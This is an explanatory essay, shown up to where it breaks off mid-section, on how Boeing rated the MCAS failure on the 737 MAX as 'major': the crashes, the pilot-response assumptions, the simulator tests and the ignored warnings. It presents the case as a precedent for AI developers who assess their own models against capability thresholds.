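# The Boeing 737 MAX MCAS hazard classification as a precedent for AI developers who assess their own models

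## Background: MCAS, the two crashes and capability thresholds

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX, a single-aisle airliner that entered passenger service in May 2017. It pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor showed the wing meeting the air at too steep an angle. False sensor readings activated MCAS on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both crews lost control and the aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. During the design, Boeing had rated an unwanted activation of MCAS as "major", two steps below the worst rating. Boeing employees acting on behalf of the US regulator had done much of the work of checking the aircraft against the safety rules.

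AI developers now make similar judgments. A company that builds a powerful model tests it for dangerous abilities and decides, largely from its own tests, whether the model needs stronger protection. Outsiders rarely see how these decisions are made. The 737 MAX is an exception. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the committee's Democratic staff, draws on an estimated 600,000 pages of records from Boeing, the regulator, airlines and others. Boeing's rating rested on a prediction about what pilots would do in one particular situation, so some of the engineering needs explaining first.

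### Larger engines on an old airframe

In 2011 Boeing faced competition from a more fuel-efficient version of the Airbus A320 and believed it had no time to design a new aircraft. It chose instead to put larger, more efficient engines on the 737, which was first certified in 1967. The 737 sits low because passengers in those days often boarded by stairs and ground crews lifted luggage into the hold by hand. On the previous generation of 737, the engines cleared the ground by 17 inches, compared with 29 on Boeing's 757. Larger engines would not fit in the same place, so Boeing mounted them further forward and higher on the wings.

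The new engines changed how the aircraft handled at high angles of attack. The angle of attack is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Lift increases with this angle until the wing stalls, which means it loses lift and the aircraft begins to fall. According to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, the engines and their casings tended to pitch the nose up further at high angles of attack. An aircraft already close to a stall would therefore tend to move closer to it.

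The 737 MAX also had a narrower problem related to certification. In a wind-up turn, a test maneuver flown fast and at a high angle of attack, the control column should resist the pilot's pull smoothly. According to the House committee staff, pilots felt the resistance slacken on the 737 MAX. Boeing considered small metal vanes on the wings, but they did not solve the problem satisfactorily, so it settled on software. This software, MCAS, at first covered only the faster part of the speed range, but Boeing later extended it to low speeds.

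### How MCAS moved the tail

Two sets of surfaces at the tail raise and lower the nose. The pilot's control column moves the elevators, which make immediate corrections. The horizontal stabilizer, the small wing to which the elevators attach, pivots more slowly and sets the attitude the aircraft holds when nobody is pushing or pulling the column. Adjusting the stabilizer is called trimming. If it is badly out of position, the pilot has to push or pull the column continuously to counteract it, which is tiring.

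The stabilizer on the 737 MAX travels through about 17 degrees. A cockpit indicator shows its position in units, where 0 is fully nose-down and about 4 is neutral. One electric motor moves the stabilizer on commands from switches on the pilots' control wheels or from automatic systems. Two cutout switches can disconnect the motor, and the crew then has to move the stabilizer by turning a wheel by hand.

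MCAS worked through the same motor. The fullest account of its logic is in KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the final report of Indonesia's transport safety committee on the first crash. In the version that airlines received, the sequence ran like this:

1. A flight control computer read the angle-of-attack sensor, a vane on the side of the fuselage. The aircraft had two computers and two sensors, one on each side, but only one computer ran MCAS on a given flight and it used only the sensor on its own side.
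2. If the autopilot was off, the flaps were up and the reading exceeded a threshold, MCAS moved the stabilizer nose-down. The size of the movement depended on the angle and the speed, with a maximum of 2.5 degrees in slow flight and 0.65 degrees in fast flight.
3. Once the angle fell below a reset threshold, MCAS moved the stabilizer back to where it had started.
4. The pilot could stop or reverse the movement at any time with the trim switches. Doing so also reset the system. If the reading was still high five seconds later, MCAS trimmed nose-down again.

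When the sensor works, MCAS stops once the nose drops and the angle of attack falls. If the sensor is stuck at a high value, MCAS trims the nose down again five seconds after the pilot trims it up, and this cycle repeats for the rest of the flight. According to KNKT, the designers assumed that pilots would use their trim switches to return the aircraft completely to neutral each time. A pilot who trimmed back only part of the way began the next cycle with the aircraft still trimmed partly nose-down.

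Pulling back on the control column of a 737 normally interrupts any nose-down movement of the stabilizer. MCAS had to work while the pilot was pulling back, because that is how an aircraft gets to a high angle of attack, so Boeing altered the interrupt to let MCAS operate. This made a faulty MCAS activation harder to stop, since pulling back, the most natural reaction to a sinking nose, no longer kept MCAS from moving the stabilizer.

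A false angle-of-attack reading also set off the stick shaker, a motor that vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and corrupted the airspeed and altitude readings on one side of the cockpit, which produced further warnings. None of these warnings indicated a problem with the stabilizer. Boeing had meant every 737 MAX to have an alert for disagreement between the two angle-of-attack sensors, but in the delivered software the alert worked only with an optional display, which only about a fifth of airlines had chosen. Lion Air, the Indonesian airline that suffered the first crash, had not chosen it.

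### Three flights

The Lion Air aircraft had been in service for less than three months when its airspeed and altitude displays began to fail intermittently. On 28 October 2018, an engineer in Denpasar replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor. The replacement read about 21 degrees higher than the right sensor. The engineer did not record the readings from the required post-installation test, and the photographs he later provided of the test showed a different aircraft.

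That evening the aircraft flew to Jakarta. The stick shaker started just after takeoff and continued for about 96 minutes, until landing. The captain compared his display with the standby instrument, concluded that his own was wrong and handed control to the first officer, who soon found the column heavy. After three automatic nose-down movements, the first officer could barely hold it. The captain decided that the problem was a runaway stabilizer, a known failure with its own checklist, and used the cutout switches to disconnect the stabilizer motor. When he reconnected it a few minutes later, the nose-down movement returned almost immediately. He disconnected it again, and the crew trimmed the aircraft by hand for the rest of the flight.

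This crew had help from a third pilot, who was travelling in the cockpit's spare seat and noticed the aircraft diving while the captain was reaching for the handbook. It is hard to know how the flight would have gone without him. After landing, the captain told the engineer about the airspeed and altitude warnings and a pressure light, but did not mention the stick shaker or his use of the cutout switches. Maintenance staff worked on the faults he had listed and released the aircraft with the same sensor still fitted.

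Lion Air flight 610 left Jakarta with a new crew the next morning, 29 October. The stick shaker started as the nose wheel lifted. When the crew retracted the flaps, the stabilizer moved nose-down for ten seconds, from 6.1 units to 3.8. The crew extended the flaps again, which kept MCAS inactive for a couple of minutes, and then retracted them. The NTSB counted more than 20 automatic nose-down movements on the flight recorder over the next six minutes. The captain countered them, mostly keeping the stabilizer near 5 units, while the first officer searched for and then read the unreliable airspeed checklist. The airspeed readings were in fact unreliable, but the checklist did not help with the stabilizer.

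Shortly before 6:31 the captain asked the first officer to take over. The first officer's trim inputs were mostly too short to undo what MCAS had done. In the last minute the stabilizer moved from 5.4 units to 0.3, almost fully nose-down, while he pulled on the column with 65 pounds of force, then 82, then 93. The aircraft was falling at more than 10,000 feet per minute shortly before the recording stopped. It had been in the air for about eleven minutes, and all 189 people on board died.

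Nine days later the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued an emergency directive that described the effects of a false angle-of-attack reading. The FAA told pilots to follow the runaway-stabilizer checklist and leave the stabilizer trim switches in the cutout position for the rest of the flight. Pilots of the 737 MAX had written instructions for this failure by the time Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019.

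Just after liftoff, the left angle-of-attack sensor jumped to 74.5 degrees while the right one read about 15. The NTSB attributes this to an object, most likely a bird, breaking off the vane. When the flaps came up, MCAS trimmed the nose down for nine seconds, to 2.1 units, according to the Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022). The captain pulled back on the control column with more than 90 pounds of force and trimmed part of the way back. MCAS activated again, and he fully reversed that second movement, but the aircraft was still out of trim from the first. The crew then discussed the stabilizer trim cutout switches and set them to cutout, so MCAS's third command did not move the stabilizer.

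By then the crew had taken the main step that the directive asked for. But the stabilizer was stuck far nose-down, the engines stayed near takeoff power for most of the flight, and trimming by hand did not work, so the captain had to keep pulling back on the control column. About 32 seconds before impact, the flight recorder registered two brief nose-up inputs from the electric trim switches, which suggests that someone had reconnected the motor. Five seconds later, MCAS activated again and moved the stabilizer from 2.3 units to 1. By the end, the nose was pointing more than 40 degrees down and the airspeed had reached 500 knots. All 157 people on board died.

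Investigators disagree about how to divide the blame. The Indonesian inquiry found a combination of design flaws, inadequate training and maintenance problems (Euronews, 2019). According to the flight-tracking service Flightradar24, the Ethiopian bureau treated MCAS activation as the sole probable cause. The NTSB agreed that MCAS played a role in the second crash but objected that the Ethiopians had paid "insufficient attention" to human performance (AVweb, *NTSB Announces Detailed Criticism Of Ethiopia's Max 8 Accident Findings*, 2023).

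Boeing's rating would be hard to defend even if the NTSB is right that a better crew would have saved flight 302. Boeing had rated the failure "major" on the assumption that pilots would recognize it quickly and respond correctly. The NTSB's 2019 report found that the crews' responses on all three flights differed from one another and did not match Boeing's assumptions. Even the crew that landed safely went through three nose-down movements before using the cutout switches. If ordinary airline pilots make mistakes when several alarms go off at once, a severity rating should count those mistakes as part of the failure's severity.

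After the second crash, regulators grounded the 737 MAX worldwide for 20 months. Boeing rewrote MCAS so that it needs both sensors to agree and activates only once in response to a false reading.

### Who decides how dangerous a design is

The FAA certifies aircraft in the United States. The manufacturer must show, by analysis and testing, that its design meets the regulations, and the FAA reviews that evidence before issuing a type certificate.

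The law also lets the FAA hand over part of this work, an arrangement called delegated certification. Under the current system, Organization Designation Authorization, a manufacturer's employees can determine on the FAA's behalf whether a design complies with the rules. Boeing has held such an authorization since 2009 and selects the employees who act under it.

For AI models, the corresponding judgment usually starts from a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that a developer defines in its own policy. One example is the ability to give a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon. The policy requires stronger safeguards only for models that reach the threshold.

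To show that a model is below the threshold, a developer argues that it is safe because it cannot cause the harm in question, even if somebody tries to use it that way. This is called an inability argument. It is attractive because a model that really lacks the ability needs no further protection against that harm. But if the tests missed the ability, the developer may have few other safeguards in place.

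Boeing's severity rating for MCAS had a similar role. A severity rating determines how strict the requirements are for a system's design, crew procedures and training, so a lower rating means less design work and less training. A developer that finds its model below a capability threshold likewise avoids the cost of stronger safeguards and perhaps a delay to the release. A company that rates its own system may therefore shade the result in its own favor, knowingly or not. It may also make an honest mistake that an outside assessor would have made too, in which case independent assessment would not have helped. Determining which happened at Boeing requires examining how its engineers arrived at a rating of "major".

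## How MCAS was rated: the severity scale, the assumptions and the simulator tests

Manufacturers assign severity ratings in a functional hazard assessment, which they carry out early in a design. Engineers consider what would happen if each aircraft function stopped working or operated when it shouldn't, then classify each failure by its worst expected effect. For MCAS, the failure that mattered was unwanted activation.

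The class determines how rare the failure has to be and how much analysis the manufacturer must give the regulator. Later, in the system safety assessment, the manufacturer shows that the design meets the requirements for that class. This step checks the design against the rating, so a rating that is too low can go unnoticed.

### Four classes and their probabilities

Boeing used four classes. KNKT gives the definitions from the industry standard for these assessments, which in simpler words are:

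- **Minor:** the failure slightly reduces the safety margin or gives the crew slightly more work.
- **Major:** the failure significantly reduces the safety margin, or adds enough work to make the crew less efficient.
- **Hazardous:** the failure takes away a large part of the safety margin, or overloads the crew so badly that nobody can count on them to do their tasks accurately or completely.
- **Catastrophic:** the aircraft can no longer fly on and land safely.

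Whether a failure is rated major or hazardous depends heavily on how well the crew can cope with it. An engineer who starts by assuming that pilots will cope has largely ruled out a "hazardous" rating.

Each class also has a limit on the failure's average probability per flight hour. This is the number of times engineers expect the failure over the lives of all aircraft of the type, divided by the total hours those aircraft will fly. The table uses the limits in the FAA's current guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024). The last column applies them to a million flight hours, roughly what 300 airliners fly in a year at nine hours a day each.

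| Rating | Highest probability per flight hour | Failures tolerated in a million hours |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Major | 1 in 100,000 | 10 |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | 0.1 |
| Catastrophic | 1 in 1 billion | 0.001 |

A fleet of this size could have ten major failures a year, one hazardous failure in ten years and one catastrophic failure in a thousand years and still meet the standard. The FAA therefore tolerates a major failure 10,000 times as often as a catastrophic one. These limits are orders of magnitude, and the FAA means them to support engineers' judgment, not to replace it.

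Boeing certified the 737 MAX under an older version of this guidance, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (Advisory Circular 25.1309-1A, 1988). It had only three classes: minor, major and catastrophic. Within "major", the FAA described a more severe level, which engineers now call hazardous, at which a crew could no longer be relied on. The probability ranges were also coarser. A major failure had to be "improbable", which covered probabilities from one in 100,000 to one in a billion per flight hour. The FAA asked that the more severe major failures be rarer than the less severe ones, and it told manufacturers to agree an acceptable figure with the certification office early.

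KNKT's summary of the 1988 circular puts the limit for major failures at one in ten million. Boeing does not seem to have used that limit. According to the NTSB, a "major" rating at Boeing indicated a "remote" probability, which in the 2024 guidance starts at one in 100,000, a hundred times higher.

### The rule about single failures

Under the FAA's 2024 guidance, a manufacturer must assume that any single part can fail during a flight and must ensure that no such failure would be catastrophic, even if it calculates that the part will fail only once in a billion hours. One argument for the rule is that nobody can measure probabilities that small with much confidence. The FAA acknowledged in 1988 that data on component failures were too imprecise for accurate estimates. It also warned that a long record of a part never having failed in a particular way "can never be enough" to prove that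 it will not.

The 1988 version of the rule was broader. A single failure was not supposed to prevent safe flight and landing, or to "significantly reduce" the capability of the aircraft or the crew's ability to cope. A significant reduction is close to the definition of a major failure, so on a literal reading, one broken sensor should not have been able to cause even a major failure.

It is hard to know how much weight to give this sentence, which sets out a general design philosophy in a document that manufacturers did not have to follow if they could show compliance another way. The FAA's 2024 text limits the rule to catastrophic failures, which suggests that engineers already read it that way. But a designer who took the older wording seriously would have wanted MCAS to use a second sensor regardless of its hazard rating.

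### "Major" in ordinary flight, "hazardous" outside it

Boeing gave the unwanted activation of MCAS two ratings, each for a different flight envelope (a range of speed, angle and maneuver). Accounts of the case often mention only one of them.

Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation "major" in the normal flight envelope, which covers routine passenger flying, and "hazardous" in the wider operational envelope, which includes maneuvers such as the wind-up turn. For the normal envelope, KNKT describes two versions of the failure that Boeing assessed in late 2012. In one, MCAS moved the stabilizer 0.6 degrees, the most its software then allowed. In the other, the stabilizer ran nose-down for three seconds.

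In both crashes, MCAS activated during a normal climb after takeoff, and the NTSB treats "major", the rating for the normal flight envelope, as the one that applied.

The "hazardous" rating did not by itself force a stricter design, perhaps partly because airliners rarely leave the normal envelope. The 1988 circular let manufacturers include the probability of a random condition when they calculated how often a failure would coincide with it. Suppose an airliner spends one hour in a thousand outside the normal envelope and its sensor gives MCAS a false reading once in 100,000 hours. The two would coincide once in 100 million hours, well inside the limit of once in ten million hours for a hazardous failure. With numbers like these, a design that only just met the limit for "major" in ordinary flight would also meet the limit for "hazardous" outside the normal envelope.

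This makes the normal-envelope rating more important still. Ordinary flight has no such discount, because an airliner is in it nearly all the time.

### What a "major" rating permitted

According to a KNKT finding quoted by the aviation website AirInsight, the rating meant Boeing did not have to carry out a failure modes and effects analysis or a fault tree analysis, because only "hazardous" and "catastrophic" failures required them.

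In a failure modes and effects analysis, engineers suppose that a component fails and trace the effects upwards through the aircraft's systems. For example, they might suppose that the angle-of-attack sensor sticks at a high value, then follow the consequences through every system that uses the reading. On the 737 MAX, they would have found in a single analysis that this failure can set off the stick shaker, make the airspeed and altitude readings wrong, and activate MCAS.

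A fault tree analysis works in the opposite direction, starting from an unwanted event, such as MCAS pushing the nose down, and tracing back to everything that could cause it. If two things have to go wrong together, the tree shows both. A false activation of MCAS needed only one false reading, and a fault tree would have shown that. Both analyses would have made it harder to think about the moving stabilizer without also thinking about the sensor, though neither guarantees that anyone will change the design.

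The "major" rating also made it possible to rely on one sensor, because it allowed a false activation as often as once in 100,000 hours. If Boeing had rated the failure "catastrophic", the rule about single failures would have excluded the design. With a "hazardous" rating in ordinary flight, the design might still have been allowed, but Boeing would have had to show that a false activation happened no more than once in ten million hours. That would be hard to show for one small vane on the outside of an aircraft, where birds can hit it and mechanics can install it wrongly.

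If MCAS uses two sensors that each go wrong once in 100,000 hours, and the faults are independent, both go wrong in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. However, MCAS then has to switch off whenever the two disagree, so the aircraft loses the function more often. That loss mattered little, because MCAS existed to improve handling in situations that passenger flights rarely encounter.

Boeing had already built a safer version of MCAS for the KC-46, a US Air Force tanker based on its 767 airliner. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's staff reported that the tanker's MCAS compares readings from two angle-of-attack sensors and lets the pilot override it with the control column, while the 737 MAX version had neither safeguard.

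The tanker shows that Boeing's engineers knew how to build a two-sensor MCAS, and the 737 MAX already had the second sensor. The two aircraft do different jobs, however, so the comparison does not prove that the engineers should have copied the tanker's design.

### How much the rating asked of pilots

A "major" rating for MCAS made sense only if pilots could be relied on to handle the failure. Suppose false activations happen once in 100,000 hours, the most the table allows for a "major" failure, and every crew that fails to recover crashes. To keep such crashes to one in a billion hours, no more than one crew in 10,000 could fail to recover.

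Boeing never had to estimate the probability of pilot error. In its 1988 circular, the FAA took the view that nobody could sensibly put numbers on crew errors. A manufacturer instead judged whether the task was reasonable. If pilots could realistically be expected to do it correctly and on time, the manufacturer could take full credit for their action, meaning it could assume they would always do it. This is an understandable way round a hard measurement problem, but it treats a high probability of success as a certainty.

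In service, two of the three crews that faced the failure crashed. Three flights are far too few to estimate a rate, but this result would be very unlikely if the true rate were one in 10,000.

The NTSB lists four assumptions about pilots that Boeing used when it assessed MCAS:

1. Pilots will readily recognize an unwanted input from a system and can counter it by moving the flight controls in the usual way, without a special procedure.
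2. Countering the failure will not take exceptional skill or strength.
3. Pilots will act immediately to relieve any heavy force on the controls, by trimming or by changing the aircraft's configuration or flight conditions.
4. Pilots will follow the emergency procedures they have learned by heart.

Together, these assumptions describe a sensible sequence. The nose drops, the pilot pulls back on the column, feels that it is heavy, and uses the trim to relieve the force. If the stabilizer keeps moving, the pilot recognizes a runaway and carries out the runaway procedure from memory. In a 2019 presentation to the NTSB, Boeing justified the "major" rating on similar grounds. It said pilots would notice the turning trim wheel, the changing flight path or the heavier column, and could return to level flight with the column alone or by using the trim.

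The first assumption is plausible insofar as pilots would notice the stabilizer moving, because a large wheel beside the pilot's knee spins when it does. But the speed trim system, an older automatic function on the 737, also turns that wheel in normal flight, so a turning wheel does not necessarily mean that something is wrong. The captain of the flight from Denpasar noticed the movement but attributed it to the speed trim system, which he knew, and after the flight he reported that system "running to the wrong direction".

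The second assumption held for a single activation but failed when several activations added up. US and Indonesian rules set a limit of 75 pounds on the force a pilot should have to apply to the pitch control for a short time with both hands. Pilots on both accident flights pulled with more than 90 pounds. Boeing could fairly reply that neither crew would have faced such forces if it had trimmed fully after each activation, but that reply depends on the third assumption.

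The third assumption came from FAA guidance on flight testing, which told manufacturers to assume that pilots would trim away heavy forces at once. Pilots did trim on all three flights, but the assumption doesn't address how much they trim. A pilot who is also dealing with several alarms may press the switch only until the column feels manageable and then turn to something else, and that much trim was not enough to counter MCAS.

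The fourth assumption depended on pilots identifying the failure. Boeing told the NTSB that pilots would recognize "continuous" nose-down movement as a runaway stabilizer. But MCAS moved the stabilizer in bursts, which could look to a pilot like a fault that kept responding to correction. On the flight from Denpasar, the captain used the cutout switches two minutes and 22 seconds after his urgency call to air traffic control.

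### What Boeing tried in the simulator

Boeing wrote the assumptions down and also had pilots experience the failure in its engineering simulator, a cockpit on a moving platform. KNKT describes two scenarios from late 2012. In the first, the stabilizer ran away during a wind-up turn, which tested the operational envelope. In the second, it ran away in level flight and the pilot had to recover with the wings level, which tested the normal envelope.

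Boeing's engineers simulated the failure by moving the stabilizer at the speed and for the length of time that MCAS would have moved it. The pilots could see the trim wheel turning and the nose going down, and they could feel the column getting heavier. Because the simulation did not include a false angle-of-attack reading, it did not trigger the stick shaker or the alerts for disagreement between the two pilots' airspeed and altitude displays.

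Boeing told investigators that it was studying how pilots responded to an unwanted activation "regardless of underlying cause". This approach has some logic, because engineers may not be able to list every cause of a failure at an early stage, and testing the effect covers them all at once. It works well if the cause produces no other effects that the pilot would notice, as with a software error that only moved the stabilizer.

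The pilots in the simulator had only one symptom, and it correctly indicated the problem. A false angle-of-attack reading is very different because it has many other effects that pilots see and feel. When MCAS first moved the stabilizer on the accident flights, the crews were already dealing with the stick shaker and conflicting instruments, which gave them good reason to think that their problem was airspeed.

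The simulator runs were also easier than the real failure because each began with the aircraft in trim. The website AirlineRatings, summarizing KNKT's report, adds that Boeing did not look at repeated false activations, which both crews faced.

KNKT also records that Boeing let the stabilizer run to its limit and beyond before the pilot acted. The pilots could then recover with the elevators alone, without using the cutout switches. This is good evidence that the aircraft was controllable after one activation, but weak evidence that pilots would understand what was happening, because a pilot in such a test expects a failure and only has to correct it. Boeing needed evidence of both to support its rating.

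When Boeing ran its simulator sessions in 2012, it already had access to evidence that alarms interfere with diagnosis. In 1996, an FAA human factors team cited by the NTSB warned that the variety of secondary alerts in some aircraft made it difficult for crews to pick out the primary failure. Other research cited by the NTSB found that competing alerts can narrow a pilot's attention and delay the right response. In 2009, an Air France Airbus crashed into the Atlantic after ice blocked its airspeed probes. French investigators concluded that the stream of failure messages had not helped the crew connect the problem with the right procedure.

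### Four seconds and ten seconds

One of Boeing's own simulator results from 2012 supported a higher severity rating. According to the House committee staff, one pilot took about four seconds to respond to an unwanted activation and kept the aircraft under control. Another, a Boeing test pilot, took more than ten seconds and judged the outcome "catastrophic" because the aircraft had picked up too much speed to recover.

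A Boeing engineer then asked whether the company should classify the failure as catastrophic, but it did not. Boeing repeated the result in six coordination sheets, internal documents in which engineering groups set out what they had agreed about the design. The FAA did not learn of the result from these sheets.

On the more charitable of two readings, the slow run was an extreme case. Certification does not require an aircraft to survive every possible delay in the pilot's response, and many failures would become catastrophic if a pilot ignored them for long enough. If most pilots respond in about four seconds, a ten-second response might reflect one bad run more than the design.

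But this pilot was a Boeing test pilot, who knew the aircraft better than almost anyone who would fly it. He was in a simulator session that Boeing had arranged to study exactly this failure, with no stick shaker or false airspeed to distract him. If he could need ten seconds in those conditions, some airline pilots would surely need at least that long in worse ones. The rating allowed for very few such pilots, perhaps one crew in 10,000.

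The slow run also seems to conflict with KNKT's account, in which pilots could counter the failures with the elevators alone. The two can both be true, because a pilot who pulls back after a few seconds may recover easily, while one who waits ten seconds is already in a fast dive. If so, the rating depended on reaction time, and Boeing needed to know how much pilots' reaction times varied, not only the typical time, but two test runs were too few to measure that variation.

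Boeing took its assumed pilot reaction time from the FAA. According to AirlineRatings, Boeing followed guidance that pilots would respond to a change in flight conditions within three seconds, but the Lion Air pilots took longer. Even the faster of the two simulator pilots in 2012 seems to have taken slightly more than three seconds.

After the second crash, the FAA set up the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel with technical experts from its own staff, NASA and foreign aviation authorities. The panel's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) reported that no studies supported the reaction times manufacturers were assuming. The three-second figure may be about right for a pilot who has one clear warning and nothing else to do. But no studies had established its limits, so an engineer could not tell from the guidance when it stopped applying.

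### Boeing's defense and the NTSB's answer

Boeing's main defense of the rating was that it had followed the rules. It told the NTSB that it used the same assumptions to assess flight control failures on all its aircraft models, and that these assumptions were consistent with FAA regulations and the FAA's guide to flight testing. The NTSB agreed that they were consistent.

This defense has some merit, because earlier Boeing aircraft had flown for decades with ratings that rested on the same assumptions. An engineer who applied them to MCAS was doing what colleagues had done before with the regulator's approval, and had no obvious reason to treat this system differently.

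According to the NTSB, the FAA let manufacturers assume that pilots would respond correctly partly on the basis that the manufacturers had designed their systems and warnings to minimize crew errors. The regulations also required the analysis to consider the warnings the crew would receive and the action they would have to take. Boeing had considered an unwanted activation of MCAS, but it had not examined all the alerts that could come with it, either in the simulator or in its safety assessment. The NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions "did not adequately consider and account for" the effect of multiple alerts on pilots' responses.

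The 1988 circular supports the NTSB here. The FAA allowed credit for a pilot's action only if the pilot could take it in the time available, without exceptional skill or strength and without endangering other safety tasks. It told manufacturers to consider the warning information and the complexity of the action, and to look for factors that would make a failure worse, such as unrelated conditions that would reduce the crew's ability to cope. If a manufacturer has to consider bad weather that coincides with a failure, it surely has to consider alarms that the failure itself sets off.

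So Boeing could assume a competent response, but it should have looked at what the pilots would face before treating that assumption as settled. The NTSB also criticized the FAA for never giving manufacturers clear direction on how to account for several alerts at once. A joint study by the FAA and the industry had reported in 2002 that no method existed for estimating the probability of human error in a particular design, and that the existing ways of judging it were not very satisfactory. In 2019 the NTSB was still concerned that better methods were neither common nor required.

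The FAA made the missing step explicit when it revised the circular in 2024. A manufacturer that relies on pilots must now verify that they will recognize the warning and can reasonably be expected to act successfully and in time. It must also consider what happens if they respond late or not at all.

The NTSB suspected that other aircraft had the same weakness. It asked the FAA to alert regulators abroad and to make manufacturers re-examine every other airliner with a US type certificate for which they had assumed that pilots would respond immediately and correctly. If the suspicion was right, an independent assessor who applied the FAA's guidance to MCAS in 2012 might well have chosen "major" too. The guidance would explain the assumed reaction time and perhaps even the missing alarms, but not why Boeing kept the rating after its own test pilot had called the failure catastrophic.

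## Why the rating did not change after a redesign, engineers' questions and the first crash

Boeing rated the hazard from MCAS as "major" in 2012, then extended the system to low speeds and raised the maximum amount it could move the stabilizer from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. Boeing and the FAA had several chances to reconsider the rating during development and again after the first crash. Each time, they treated it as correct until someone proved otherwise.

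### The redesign of March 2016

In test flights, Boeing's pilots found that the 737 MAX also handled poorly when it approached a stall at low speed. Engineers proposed extending MCAS to deal with this. The program's leaders approved the change on 30 March 2016, according to the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's staff. Control surfaces have less effect in slower air, so the extended version needed larger stabilizer movements.

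The original MCAS software activated only if it detected both a high angle of attack and a high G-force, the extra load people on board feel in a tight turn. Passenger flights rarely produce such a load, so a false sensor reading alone would seldom have activated MCAS. In the version that airlines received, a single false reading could activate it.

The larger movement also left less room for mistakes. Neutral is about 4 units, or about four degrees, from the nose-down limit. If the pilot did nothing, the new MCAS could cover that distance in two activations, while the original would have needed seven. In a simulator, Indonesian investigators found that two uncorrected activations made the control column too heavy to move.

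KNKT reports that pilots assessed the new version in a simulator and that the rating stayed the same. However, Boeing's functional hazard assessment still gave the earlier limits on MCAS's movement, as the company acknowledged in a presentation to the FAA on 17 December 2018, seven weeks after the first crash. Boeing had also analyzed the effects of single and combined part failures before the redesign, and it decided that the change did not require a new analysis.

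That analysis had a gap even for the old design. Boeing's engineers had identified a single false angle-of-attack reading as a possible failure but relied on their own judgment instead of analyzing it. They did consider a far less likely case, in which one sensor was lost and the other then gave a false reading, but accepted it without a simulator test because it was extremely improbable.

The assumed reaction time may explain why a fourfold increase in stabilizer movement worried so few people. If pilots always stop the stabilizer within about three seconds, it hardly matters whether MCAS would otherwise keep moving it for another seven. Boeing had tested a three-second runaway in 2012, and under that assumption the test also covered the new design. But the rating then depended almost entirely on how fast pilots reacted, and the slow simulator run had cast doubt on that.

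Boeing issued a new version of its MCAS coordination sheet on 30 March 2016, the day the leaders approved the redesign, and the sheet still included the catastrophic result from the slow run. In the same passage, the engineers justified the "hazardous" rating for extreme maneuvers partly by "pilot training to recognize the runaway". A few hours after the approval, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

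Few people outside Boeing could have asked for a new rating. Courthouse News reported that the Department of Transportation's inspector general found that FAA flight-test staff knew about the redesign, but certification engineers said they did not know about it.

### The engineers' questions

On 17 December 2015, before the redesign, a Boeing engineer asked colleagues by email whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single angle-of-attack sensor or whether the software did some checking. The engineer was also an authorized representative, appointed to act for the FAA in certification. The software had no check that would have caught the false readings on the accident flights, and Boeing certified it with one sensor.

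House committee staff cite a Bloomberg count of at least 140 cases since the early 1990s in which birds or ground equipment damaged these sensors on US aircraft. At least 25 such cases in the US, Canada and Europe set off cockpit alerts or caused emergencies. That is a low rate over decades of flying, but it was reason enough to work out what MCAS would do when a sensor failed.

On 13 June 2016, a test pilot flying slowly found that the redesigned MCAS removed whatever trim he put in. The engineer who had asked about the single sensor saw in the flight data that MCAS was making the aircraft oscillate, and recommended that Boeing log the problem for further examination.

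Two days later, an engineer asked what would happen if MCAS received a faulty angle of attack or Mach number (speed relative to the speed of sound). A colleague replied that "if they are faulty then MCAS shuts down immediately".

This was wrong for the failure on Lion Air flight 610. The colleague may have been thinking of a sensor that sends no signal, or a signal that a computer can recognize as invalid. The Lion Air sensor sent a normal signal, but its reading was about 21 degrees too high. A computer can catch such an error only by comparing the reading with something else, such as the sensor on the other side of the aircraft, and MCAS did not do this.

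On 16 June, another engineer asked whether the trim problem was a safety or a certification issue. Four days later, a colleague replied that they did not think it was a safety issue, except that a pilot could fight MCAS and "over time find themselves in a large mistrim", meaning that the stabilizer would end up far out of position. Lion Air flight 610 later crashed much as this exception describes.

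At a meeting on 22 June, the participants decided to raise the angle at which MCAS activated, so that it would stop interfering at the speed where the test pilot had encountered the problem. The change is described in the meeting notes as an "easy fix" with "no real requirement violation", and Boeing planned no further flight tests. The change helped when the sensor was working, but it did little about a sensor stuck at a very high value, because that value would exceed the new threshold too.

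Even the claim about requirements is doubtful. Boeing's coordination sheet required that MCAS have no "objectionable interaction with the piloting of the airplane", and software that undoes a pilot's trim seems at least close to such an interaction.

The meeting's participants also discussed false sensor readings. They concluded that other systems, such as the stick shaker, would also react to the failure, and that "MCAS is small in comparison". They saw no need for a redesign.

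So the people in the room knew that one false reading could set off the stick shaker and MCAS together. They took the stick shaker as a reason to worry less about MCAS. The NTSB later concluded nearly the opposite, that the other alarms made an MCAS activation harder for pilots to deal with. Less than three months earlier, Boeing had also quadrupled how far MCAS could move the stabilizer. Someone could have tested the judgment by feeding a false sensor reading into the simulator and letting all the alarms go off.

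It is easy to judge these engineers unfairly, because House committee staff already knew about the crashes when they picked a few emails out of hundreds of thousands of pages. Boeing's engineers must have asked many other questions about parts of the aircraft that turned out to be fine, and reopening a severity rating after every question would make it impractical to finish an airliner. Boeing says that a group of technical experts and pilots considered the problem and concluded that crews could manage it with well-understood techniques.

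Within about a week in June, colleagues asked about a false reading, a fight over the trim and a gradual loss of trim, all involving a system that Boeing had just made four times as powerful. It would have been reasonable to ask whether all three could happen on the same flight.

### Why repeated activations counted as one

In the December 2018 presentation, Boeing told the FAA that during development its engineers and test pilots had discussed repeated false activation and "deemed [it] no worse than single unintended MCAS activation". The reasons were in the email summarizing the meeting of 22 June 2016 but not in Boeing's formal certification records.

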